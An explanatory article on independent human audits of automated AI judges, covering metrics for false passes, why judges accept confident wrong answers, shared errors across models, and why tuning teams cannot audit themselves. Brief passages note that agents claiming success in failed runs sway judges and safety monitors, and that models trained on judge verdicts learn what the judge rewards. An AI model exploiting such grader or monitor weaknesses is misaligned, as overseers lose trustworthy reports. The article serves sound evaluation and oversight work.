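# Independent human audits of automated AI judges: finding the confident wrong answers they pass

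## What an automated judge does and what a human audit checks

An automated judge is a language model or test program that grades an AI system's answers in place of a person. AI developers rely on such judges because their systems produce far more answers than people could read. One mistake that is especially easy to overlook is the false pass, in which the judge accepts a wrong answer or rates it highly. In a human audit, people who had no part in building the judge look for false passes. They read a sample of the answers it passed, decide for themselves which are right, and work out how often the judge was mistaken.

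A test program applies fixed checks, such as running a piece of code and comparing the results with the expected ones. A language-model judge reads the question, the answer and a judge prompt, which contains the instructions, grading criteria and examples that a team has written for it. It returns a pass or fail, or a score, often from 1 to 5. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes test programs as cheap and reproducible but brittle, since they can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Language-model judges handle free-form answers better, but their grades vary from run to run, and the guide recommends calibrating them against human experts.

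### Writing and tuning a judge prompt

The consultant Hamel Husain describes one procedure in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*. A team picks one subject expert, who reads a few dozen outputs, marks each as pass or fail and writes a critique explaining why. The team adds these critiques to the judge prompt as worked examples. It then runs the judge on outputs the expert has also graded, looks at the disagreements, revises the prompt and tries again.

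Husain's example is a judge for Honeycomb, a software company whose assistant turned plain-English requests into database queries. The judge's prompt explained the query language, gave some guidelines and showed three graded queries. One was a response to the request "show me slowest trace" (a trace is the record of a single operation in a computer system). The query found the longest duration but did not group the results by trace, so the user would have learned how slow the slowest trace was but not which trace it was. The expert, Phillip Carter, failed it. After three rounds of revision, the judge agreed with Carter on more than 90% of examples. Carter also said the judge's critiques had exposed inconsistencies in how he handled edge cases.

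Grades like Carter's are tuning labels, which are human grades that a team uses to choose or improve the judge prompt. Agreement with them makes the judge look more accurate than it is, because the team keeps revising the prompt until agreement is high. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shreya Shankar advise teams to label 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure and split them into three groups. About 10 to 20% may appear in the prompt, 40 to 45% guide the revisions, and the rest go unused until one final test.

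Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) benefited from having a separate set of human-labelled texts in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. Their judge scored, from 1 to 5, how faithfully a text reproduced a set of facts. They labelled 540 texts by hand, used them to tune the judge prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, and labelled another 108 texts as a check. They measured agreement with the human labels by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which penalises large differences in score more than small ones. DeepSeek's kappa fell from 0.555 on the tuning texts to 0.350 on the new ones. Kimi K3, with the same prompt, scored 0.712 on the tuning texts and 0.711 on the new ones.

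Held-out labels of this sort are not audit labels. Audit labels come from outside the evaluation loop (the people, labels, prompts and models that build, tune and run the judge). Auditors collect them after the team has frozen the judge, and nobody uses them for tuning. Because Kochelka and colleagues wrote both sets of labels themselves, their second set could not expose a mistaken standard they shared with the prompt, though it could expose a prompt that fitted its examples too closely.

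### Where the verdicts go

The harm a false pass does depends on how people use the verdict. On a benchmark, it inflates a score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) concerns a benchmark of 500 programming problems, with solutions graded by test programs. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models, and OpenAI tracked the skills it measured as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for assessing severe risks.

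Product teams also run judges on every change to a system and before launch, as Anthropic recommends, so a false pass can let a faulty version through. When a judge filters training data, any bad example it passes stays in for the next model to learn from. False passes are more serious in safety work. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three models as judges of replies to users showing signs of psychosis, with criteria such as whether the reply validates a delusion. A false pass in that setting, or from a judge monitoring a system already in use, means a harmful reply is recorded as safe.

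### Four outcomes and their measures

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, of which 80 are right. It passes 76 of the right answers and 9 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 76 | 9 (false passes) | 85 |
| Judge fails it | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the judge gives scores, someone must first decide which scores count as a pass. Filling in the columns also requires knowing the truth, and an audit uses careful human labels as a substitute.

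Agreement is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the truth, here 76 + 11 out of 100, or 87%. The false-pass share is the fraction of passed answers that are wrong, here 9 of 85, or 10.6%. The miss rate is the fraction of wrong answers that the judge passes, here 9 of 20, or 45%, despite the 87% agreement. Agreement is high mainly because 80 of the 100 answers were right, so a judge that passed every answer unread would score 80%.

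Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for this. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement to be expected by chance, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

C is the agreement we would expect if the judge handed out its 85 passes and 15 fails at random. In that case, 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of the answers would be right and passed, and 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% would be wrong and failed, so C is 0.71. Kappa is then (0.87 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.55. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

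Kappa can be quite different even when the agreement rate is nearly the same. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable AI behaviour, a judge matched human raters 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. These figures imply chance agreement of about 54%, so the two labels were much closer to evenly split than in the example above.

After testing 21 judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend kappa over raw agreement as the headline figure. Kappa is still not enough for measuring false passes, because it treats passing a wrong answer and failing a right one alike. Suppose 85 of another 100 answers are right, and the judge passes 76 of those and 4 of the 15 wrong ones. Agreement is again 87% and kappa is again 0.55, but the false-pass share is now 5%, less than half of what it was, and the miss rate is 27%.

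A single kappa can also average over very uneven performance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies, but agreement can vary widely within a single study. In the psychosis study, the three judges had overall kappas between 0.56 and 0.75, while kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples of the gap between how often a judge's verdicts are correct and how many wrong answers it catches, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers on a text benchmark, 84% of its verdicts were correct. GPT-5.5 had answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would have been correct almost as often. On a benchmark that includes images, GPT-5.5 as a judge passed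 84% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

The false-pass share and the miss rate answer different questions. Someone who relies on passed answers wants the former. The miss rate describes the judge's ability to catch errors, and it carries over more easily from one set of answers to another, provided that the errors are of a similar kind. If w is the fraction of answers that are wrong, m the miss rate and s the fraction of right answers that the judge passes, then

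false-pass share = wm / (wm + (1 − w)s)

In the worked example, w is 0.20, m is 0.45 and s is 0.95, which gives a false-pass share of 10.6%. If half the answers were wrong, the same judge's false-pass share would rise to 32%. *AI Evals* recommends 30 to 50 passes and the same number of fails in the final test. That mix is sensible for measuring how the judge treats right and wrong answers separately, but it will overstate the false-pass share of a system that is usually right.

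An auditor can estimate the false-pass share by reading only passed answers. To estimate the miss rate, the auditor also needs to read some failed answers to find out how many wrong answers the judge caught.

### Three things called confidence

Suppose a chatbot is asked when a certain bridge opened and replies, "The bridge opened in 1932." The tone is confident, with no "probably" or "as far as I know". Asked how likely its answer is to be correct, the chatbot might say 70%. A judge might then give the answer 5 out of 5. People call the tone, the chatbot's estimate and the judge's score "confidence", but one can be high while another is low.

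Choi and colleagues kept the last two separate. They asked each answering model for a probability from 1 to 100 that its answer was correct, and each judge for a verdict and a probability of its own. The answering models' probabilities were informative but often far too high. On the benchmark with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, by amounts ranging from about 10 to almost 60 percentage points.

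An auditor can always observe tone in the text, though two readers may need a written rule to agree on what counts as hedging. The stated probability is available only if the team asked the model for it and stored the reply. Asking again during the audit produces a new number, which may differ from the one the model would have given at the time. The judge's score should be in the evaluation records. None of the three reveals any certainty the model may have had internally.

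Here, a confident wrong answer is a wrong answer that the model states without hedging or to which it assigns a high probability. This definition doesn't depend on the judge's score, so a judge may fail a confident wrong answer or pass a hedged one. Auditors look for confident wrong answers that are also false passes, because readers can't tell from the wording or the grade that anything is wrong. Choi and colleagues point out that auditors would miss many of these cases if they mainly checked answers to which models assign low probabilities.

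### Why passed answers need a check of their own

Failed answers usually get a second look. Anthropic's guide says that failures "should seem fair" and tells teams to read the record of a failed task to see whether the model or the grader was at fault. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several problems, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the problems fixed and fewer restrictions on how the model worked, it scored 95%. The guide also tells teams to read records from many attempts before trusting any score, but in this example the low score raised suspicion.

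OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also started from failures. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that required details the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Selecting problems this way is unlikely to reveal tests that are too lax, because models tend to pass those problems. In a July 2026 audit of the replacement benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI said that failures should reflect real limits of the model and successes should reflect complete and valid solutions. It judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken.

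A wrongly failed answer gives someone a reason to object because it lowers their score, whereas a false pass raises it. Users may not complain about a false pass either, since those who asked because they did not know the answer will find it hard to notice that a fluent reply is wrong.

Reviewing only the failures can make the reported score less accurate. In the worked example, the judge passes 85% of answers, but only 80% are right. A team that rechecks all 15 failed answers will find the 4 that were right and change them to passes. Each correction is sound, but together they raise the reported score to 89%, which still includes the 9 false passes.

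A full audit goes through these steps, in this order:

1. Appoint auditors from outside the evaluation loop, and freeze the judge.
2. Write down what counts as a wrong answer, which scores count as a pass, how many answers people will read and what result would call for action.
3. Draw a random sample of passed answers, and of failed answers too if the audit is to estimate the miss rate.
4. Search separately for likely errors, and keep these finds out of the error rate.
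5. Have qualified people label the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.
6. Calculate the false-pass share with its margin of error, and correct the judge's reported score.
7. Publish the result, repair the judge, and audit it again with new labels.

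## Why automated judges give high marks to wrong answers

A language-model judge without an answer key has to work out whether an answer is right. When it can't, it can rely on little except how plausible the answer looks, and a capable model's wrong answers usually look plausible.

### Problems the judge cannot solve

JudgeBench, a set of 350 items from mathematics, coding and other fields, tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. When Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on it, GPT-4o chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both reached about 96%. The researchers had turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, so the models may do better in ordinary use.

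A strong judge can still fail if it lacks the evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges from three tiers of capability graded answers with and without the source document. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on right and on wrong answers. Guessing scores 0.5. Without the document, the three tiers scored 0.575, 0.565 and 0.587, so a more capable model made almost no difference. With it, every tier scored at least 0.775.

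### Errors shared with the answering model

A judge may also accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

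The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Such a judge passes any wrong answer that matches its own and fails every right answer to a question it got wrong. As a result, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Unlike this one, most judges read the answer and any reasoning before they decide, which gives them a chance to notice a mistake.

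Teams often choose a judge from a different company as a precaution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that this does little. They measured false agreement, the fraction of false claims that two models both accept. If p₁ and p₂ are the fractions that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

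The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were unrelated, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, 4% of false claims would be accepted by both. A correlation of 0.36 raises that to 9.8%, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2%.

Those correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found within and across model families, in tests of 15 models with downloadable weights. The researchers obtained the models' verdicts from simple classifiers trained on their internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second method, it was 8.4% and 8.9%, so the rate was no longer higher within families. The researchers also looked at the models' own yes-or-no responses, after correcting for a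 tendency to say yes. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. On a set of simple factual statements, less than 3% were. The models answered without reasoning first, and they judged fixed claims instead of each other's answers, so the exact rates may not carry over to working judges.

Automated judges seem especially likely to share confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted grade and writes no text. It compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors, as measured against human grades, with the verdicts of three language models on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 96% repeated Jev's wrong grade, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors were independent. Some of these errors are debatable, because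 when several people had graded the same item, they usually disagreed. Many were probably not false passes, because Jev and all three language models gave lower grades on average than people did on six of the seven sets of graded items.

Adding votes from similar judges also helps less than one might expect. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the votes of juries built from a single Qwen3 model had correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. At a correlation of 1, extra votes would add nothing. Juries built from MiniMax models had lower correlations, between 0.66 and 0.71.

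Sharing errors is different from favouring one's own work. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims for GPT, Grok and Gemini models to repeat in their answers, then had each model grade its own answers and the others'. The judges caught 78% to 91% of the errors and were not consistently worse on their own answers. Gemini caught more errors in its own answers than in those of the other two. But because the errors were planted, the results are little evidence about misconceptions that the models learned in training.

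### A lean towards acceptance

Some judges can catch an error but still tend to pass whatever they are given. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge computer-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The judges correctly recognised over 96% of the valid feedback as valid, but typically recognised less than 25% of the invalid feedback as invalid.

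The problem was hard to see in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that passed 96% of valid feedback and caught 25% of invalid feedback would agree with the human labels about 91% of the time.

A majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues raised this to 31% by marking feedback invalid if at least four judges rejected it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single judge at catching errors, caught 53.5% but also rejected 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge.

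*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 AI judges on trivia answers and reported that they tended to be lenient. But the judges that agreed best with people wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly passed. The models tested, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, are now several generations old.

Results from 2026 vary by task. In *OSReward* (2026), which covers judges of computer-use agents (AI systems that operate a computer through its screen), wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. For the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models, 60% to 65% of errors were acceptances of wrong answers. *UDHRBench* (2026) concerns judges that look for human rights violations in chatbot replies. Grok, Gemini and the Qatari model Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable replies, in Fanar's case by as much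 as twenty to one. ChatGPT more often flagged acceptable replies.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives a counter-example from legal questions. People considered 28% of the answers wrong, and the judge passed only about 3% of those, or 0.9% of all answers. It failed 15% of the right answers, some of them because they were not specific enough.

An auditor checking for leniency should compare the fraction of wrong answers the judge passes with the fraction of right answers it fails, because the ratio of wrong acceptances to wrong rejections depends partly on how many answers were wrong.

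The judge prompt can also make a judge more lenient. If it asks only whether an answer contains false statements about a certain drug, an answer about a different drug will pass. Including worked examples that mostly show passing answers can have a similar effect.

### Convincing accounts of failed work

Many answers come with an explanation of why they are right, and a judge may give the explanation more weight than the evidence. *OSReward* traces much of its judges' leniency to this. The judges were given both screenshots of the agent's actions and the agent's own account of them, but their verdicts depended far more on the account. They were most likely to miss a failed run when it ended with a claim of success. The same can happen with a safety monitor that reads a model's own reasoning.

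The length of an answer matters much less than researchers believed in 2023, when studies attributed 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts to it. Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges pairs of answers and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They used a single set of grading instructions and warn that the result may not hold with different instructions.

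Deliberate padding may still sway some verdicts, even though length may explain little about verdicts on ordinary answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports a test in which researchers added a harmless, generic passage to answers. The measured bias was 0.547 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax's much stronger models.

### Changes of wording and changes of meaning

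Tests like these check whether a judge's verdict stays the same when it should, but a good judge must also change its verdict when the content changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both properties for seven judges across four domains. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence.

Claims were edited in two ways. Some edits changed only the presentation, such as the format, the tone or the order of clauses. Stability is the fraction of these edits that left the verdict unchanged. Other edits made the claim stronger than the evidence supports, and responsiveness is the fraction of these that changed the verdict. A judge that always returned the same verdict would have a stability of 1 and a responsiveness of 0, so neither number is very informative without the other.

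Without knowing which version was the original, three people decided which edits had changed the meaning. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits intended to change the meaning. They then asked each judge for a graded score and set the cutoff between verdicts so that every judge had a stability of at least 0.90.

The verdicts rarely changed when only the wording did (average stability 0.945), but they also stayed the same after about two thirds of the edits that overstated a claim (average responsiveness 0.319).

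| Type of edit | Example | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | "some" becomes "all" | 0.445 |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | one type of river becomes another | 0.445 |
| Removal of conditions | "in dry years" disappears | 0.379 |
| Wider population | one group becomes many | 0.299 |
| Added emphasis | "improves" becomes "substantially improves" | 0.235 |
| Removal of a hedge | "may improve" becomes "improves" | 0.210 |

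The bottom row matters most for confident wrong answers, because removing a hedge turns a cautious overstatement into a confident one. The verdict stayed the same almost four times out of five when a hedge was removed.

Chen and colleagues mostly tested small and mid-sized models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most responsive, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 0.093. Some judges may have detected a change, but their scale was too coarse to show it. The stability figure also excludes edits that added padding or detail, because the three people disagreed on whether those edits changed the meaning.

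### Choosing the best-rated of several answers

Developers often have a model answer a question several times and keep the answer that the judge rates highest. An answer can get the highest rating because it is good or because the judge overrated it, so this procedure selects for the judge's errors as well as for good answers.

Suppose a model gets a hard question wrong every time, and the judge gives full marks to 10% of its wrong answers. If the model makes four attempts, the chance that at least one gets full marks is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With sixteen attempts, it is 81%. The increase will be smaller if the attempts all contain the same mistake, since the judge will tend to give them similar scores.

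In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested how well a judge chooses among four answers, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The overall correlation is higher because the two sets of scores largely agreed on which prompts get better answers. That agreement doesn't help in choosing between four answers to one prompt.

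GPT-5's choices achieved 21% of the possible gain, which is the improvement over random choice from always picking the answer with the highest reference score. It picked that answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The gain was small partly because GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about 67% of pairs. If four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and GPT-5 scores them all the same, a developer has to pick at random and gets 0.74 on average.

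In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare two answers directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and increased the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. Landesberg's figures measure lost quality, not false passes, because the study did not classify the chosen answers as right or wrong. Still, an auditor should sample from the selected answers, because those are the ones people will use.

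Training a model on a judge's verdicts has a similar effect, because the model becomes more likely to produce whatever the judge rewards. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines four judges used for this purpose on questions of fact. At their default threshold, the judges accepted 62% to 87% of all answers and rewarded 18% to 55% of the wrong ones.

### Why high agreement does not rule this out

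On MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement between a judge and people corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Developers may defend a judge by citing the 85% figure, but it includes agreement by chance, which kappa corrects for.

They attribute the gap to chance, but chance can't explain all of it. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, which with 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably account for much of the rest. The 85% excludes comparisons that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If so, a judge that picks a winner where the experts saw a tie would have a lower kappa but the same agreement rate.

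MT-Bench also does little to separate good judges from bad ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly identical agreement on it, at 84.1% and 84.8%. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, they scored 66.4% and 95.6%. Someone choosing between them by MT-Bench alone could easily pick the judge that misses far more errors.

The human labels are part of the problem. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which of two answers people had preferred, using surface features such as length and punctuation. On MT-Bench, the programs matched 67.4% of the human votes. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without checking whether the answers were true.

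Repeatability is no better as evidence that a judge is right, because a judge that passes the same wrong answer on every run is perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues gave judges the same comparisons several times. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it was also the most biased towards one position. When the researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, the answer in its favoured position won about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge with no position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988, and answers in its favoured position won about 62% of the time.

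### What stronger judges change

Stronger judges solve more problems and are less affected by irrelevant details such as the order of the answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts but 12% to 15% of those from MiniMax's models. On JudgeBench, the strongest judges that Norman and colleagues tested changed about 2% of their verdicts, compared with 38% for GPT-4o-mini.

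Leniency also decreases, though less reliably. For the best judges in *OSReward*, the ratio of wrong acceptances to wrong rejections fell from 3:1 to about 2:1. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compares five recent models with human experts on 302 answers. All but GPT-5.4 gave scores that were too high on average, by 2 to 6.6 percentage points, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 6.1. Grok 4.3 was only 2 points too high on average, but its scores for individual answers were typically off by 13 points in either direction.

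Chen and colleagues did not test any of the largest models, so it is unclear whether stronger judges respond better to changes in meaning. In the one experiment that varied both the judge's capability and its access to the source document, greater capability did not make up for a missing source.

Errors that judges share are the most likely to persist. A more accurate judge will accept fewer wrong answers, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that more of its remaining errors will match those of other accurate models. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their test with a more expensive model from each of the three companies, and 95% of the verdicts still reproduced Jev's confident errors. A team that checks its judge by running a stronger one on the same answers may therefore get the same wrong verdicts and be unable to tell which ones are wrong.

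## Why the team that tuned the judge cannot be its auditor

A second model may repeat the judge's mistakes, so people have to check the answers the judge passed. Much of the practical guidance leaves this checking to those who wrote the judge prompt. *Build an expert judge*, a guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, tells companies to have in-house specialists label 30 to 50 outputs for tuning the judge and another 15 to 20 for its final test. For beginners, *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, from the same site, suggests that developers label the data themselves or with their team.

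Tuning a judge's prompt to match human labels is a sensible way to build a judge, but it isn't an audit. Agreement with those labels overstates the judge's accuracy, because the team chose the prompt to match them. The labels and the prompt also rest on the same idea of a right answer, so both can contain the same mistakes. Finally, the team wants the judge to do well. New labels from the same people fix only the first problem.

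### Luck in the tuning labels

Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a judge prompt, and each would agree with careful human graders on 80% of all answers. The team scores every version on the same 100 labels. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so some versions will look better than others by luck. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. The team keeps that version and reports 87%, but the version will score about 80% on new answers.

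If p is the true agreement, n the number of labels and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two versions, the best score exceeds the truth by roughly

excess ≈ c × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √(1 − ρ)

Here c grows with the number of versions the team tried, from about 1.9 for 20 to 2.5 for 100. Versions of one prompt, run on one model, tend to fail on many of the same answers, which reduces the excess. With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 20 versions would score about 84%. Using 400 labels instead of 100 would reduce the excess by the same amount. Trying 100 versions with independent errors would raise the best score to about 89%.

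The effect is larger for the miss rate, because only wrong answers count towards it. If 20 of the 100 answers are wrong and every version truly passes 45% of wrong answers, the lowest measured miss rate will be about 25%.

When a team revises a judge's prompt to fix disagreements on a set of answers, the judge can really improve, but the prompt can also become fitted to the quirks of those answers. In *The reusable holdout*, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015) showed how repeated use of the same data can mislead. In one experiment, they assigned labels at random, so that no classifier could do better than chance on new data. An analyst who kept consulting the same test set while choosing variables still ended up with a classifier that seemed to beat chance.

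Their remedy was an algorithm through which the analyst queries the test set. If the training and test scores differ by no more than a threshold, it returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added. Each query reveals little about the test set, so the test set stays useful for longer. But the method needs a lot of data, and a team with 100 or 200 labels would do better to use its test set once.

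In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, DeepSeek's drop in weighted kappa on new texts looks like overfitting. The researchers had revised the prompt by looking at DeepSeek's scores. They then ran the finished prompt on Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of reasoning effort. None of these four lost more than about 0.02 on the new texts, and GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort gained 0.05. With a set of 108 texts, chance could have played a part, but agreement fell sharply only for DeepSeek, the judge used for tuning.

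Picking the best of several results misleads in the same way when the results differ because of the examples in the prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested a video question-answering system with a language model as the judge. They measured how much adding one worked example to the prompts raised the system's score. The best of five randomly drawn examples raised it by 16 points. The average gain over all five was 6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

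### A standard shared by the labels and the prompt

Chrome for Developers' course follows an AI tool that writes mottoes for companies. One of the course's judge prompts checks whether a motto suits the brand. In its worked example, "Lift big or be a loser", a motto for a gym for heavy lifters, passes because the gym wanted an aggressive tone. A different judge checks for insults.

Approving such an example may be right, but if the same designers also label the test outputs, they will probably pass similar mottoes there. The judge's verdicts will then match their labels, whether or not a gym owner would print the mottoes on a wall.

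Labeling more answers won't help a team find errors it doesn't recognize. Suppose 10% of the answers a judge passes cite a regulation that has since been replaced, and nobody on the team thinks of this as an error. The team will find none of these false passes, whether it labels 100 held-out answers or 10,000. A larger sample reduces random error, but the team makes the same mistake each time it labels one of these answers.

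Adding labellers from the same office helps only partly. Chrome for Developers warns that a judge built on one expert's labels will inherit that person's biases, and prefers to use three or more experts. It tells them to refine the grading criteria until their agreement reaches a kappa of at least 0.61. This removes personal quirks and makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes some of the disagreement that might have alerted the team to a questionable standard, and three colleagues can agree on something their customers would reject.

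The standard may not have existed before the judge did. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shreya Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automated graders. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their criteria. They added some when they saw unexpected failures and reinterpreted others. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

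Drift is useful while a team is building a judge, because people often work out what they want by seeing examples of what they don't want. This was probably part of what happened at Honeycomb, where Phillip Carter realized from the judge's critiques that he had been inconsistent. Drift is a problem for an audit because the team's standard can move towards the judge's. When a critique changes an expert's mind, agreement rises by the same amount whether the critique was correct or only persuasive. An auditor's criteria may drift too, but not towards this judge's if the auditor labels answers without seeing its verdicts.

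The judge prompt can also set a standard that nobody intended. Ahmad and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to decide whether answers about videos matched the reference answers. They tested the judge on 200 answers, changing only the four worked examples in its prompt. Two people who could not see the judge's verdicts had labelled the answers, and a language model had settled their disagreements. This process accepted 56.5% of the answers. The miss rates below are calculated from the counts.

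| Examples marked acceptable | Judge accepts | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 38% |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 46% |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 38% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 76% |

When three of the four examples in its prompt were acceptable, the judge passed three quarters of the wrong answers. The video system's measured accuracy was 26.8 points higher than with the other prompts on the full test set, and 15.6 points higher on a second dataset. Skewing the examples towards rejection caused no comparable fall in measured accuracy.

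Only one set of examples was skewed towards acceptance, and it also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The direction is better supported, because in tests with a single example, scores were 5 to 7 points higher on average when the example showed an acceptable answer. A team that tends to illustrate its criteria with good answers could therefore make its judge lenient by accident.

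In the other three rows, the judge's pass rate was close to the rate from the human labels, yet between 63 and 82 of its 200 verdicts were wrong. The rates were close because the wrong acceptances and wrong rejections roughly cancelled out. A team that compared only the two pass rates would have thought the judge was excellent.

### An interest in the result

Accountants call it a self-review threat when auditors evaluate work that they or their firm did earlier. Someone who once decided that a figure was reasonable is likely to find it reasonable again. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 therefore bars a firm that audits a listed company from keeping that company's books or designing its financial information systems.

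A team that audits a judge it tuned usually has something to gain from a good result, which lets it launch a product or publish a score. This can affect the audit even if the team is honest. Suppose the team reads 100 answers that the judge passed, of which 4 are plainly wrong and 10 are debatable. If the team gives the judge the benefit of the doubt every time, it will report a false-pass share of 4%. A stricter reader could report up to 14%, and each decision might be defensible in both cases.

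The team's interest also affects what it checks. Teams naturally recheck the labels on which the judge and the expert disagreed, and correcting the mistakes they find there raises agreement. Nobody rechecks the cases where the judge and the expert made the same mistake, so agreement can only go up. Similarly, a team whose product gained 26.8 points after it added some examples to the judge prompt would have little reason to look for an error.

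There is little direct evidence on how leniently teams grade their own judges. The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from elsewhere. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers randomly assigned other auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The less truthful auditors also came from outside the factories, so being an outsider was not enough to ensure truthful reports.

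Software engineers have a standard that separates these matters. IEEE 1012 covers verification and validation, meaning checks that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose. It describes three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence means that the checkers did not develop the system. They form their own understanding of the problem and, where possible, use their own tools.
- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to test and how, and can report its findings without the developers' approval.
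- Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so they can't end an inconvenient inquiry by cutting its funds.

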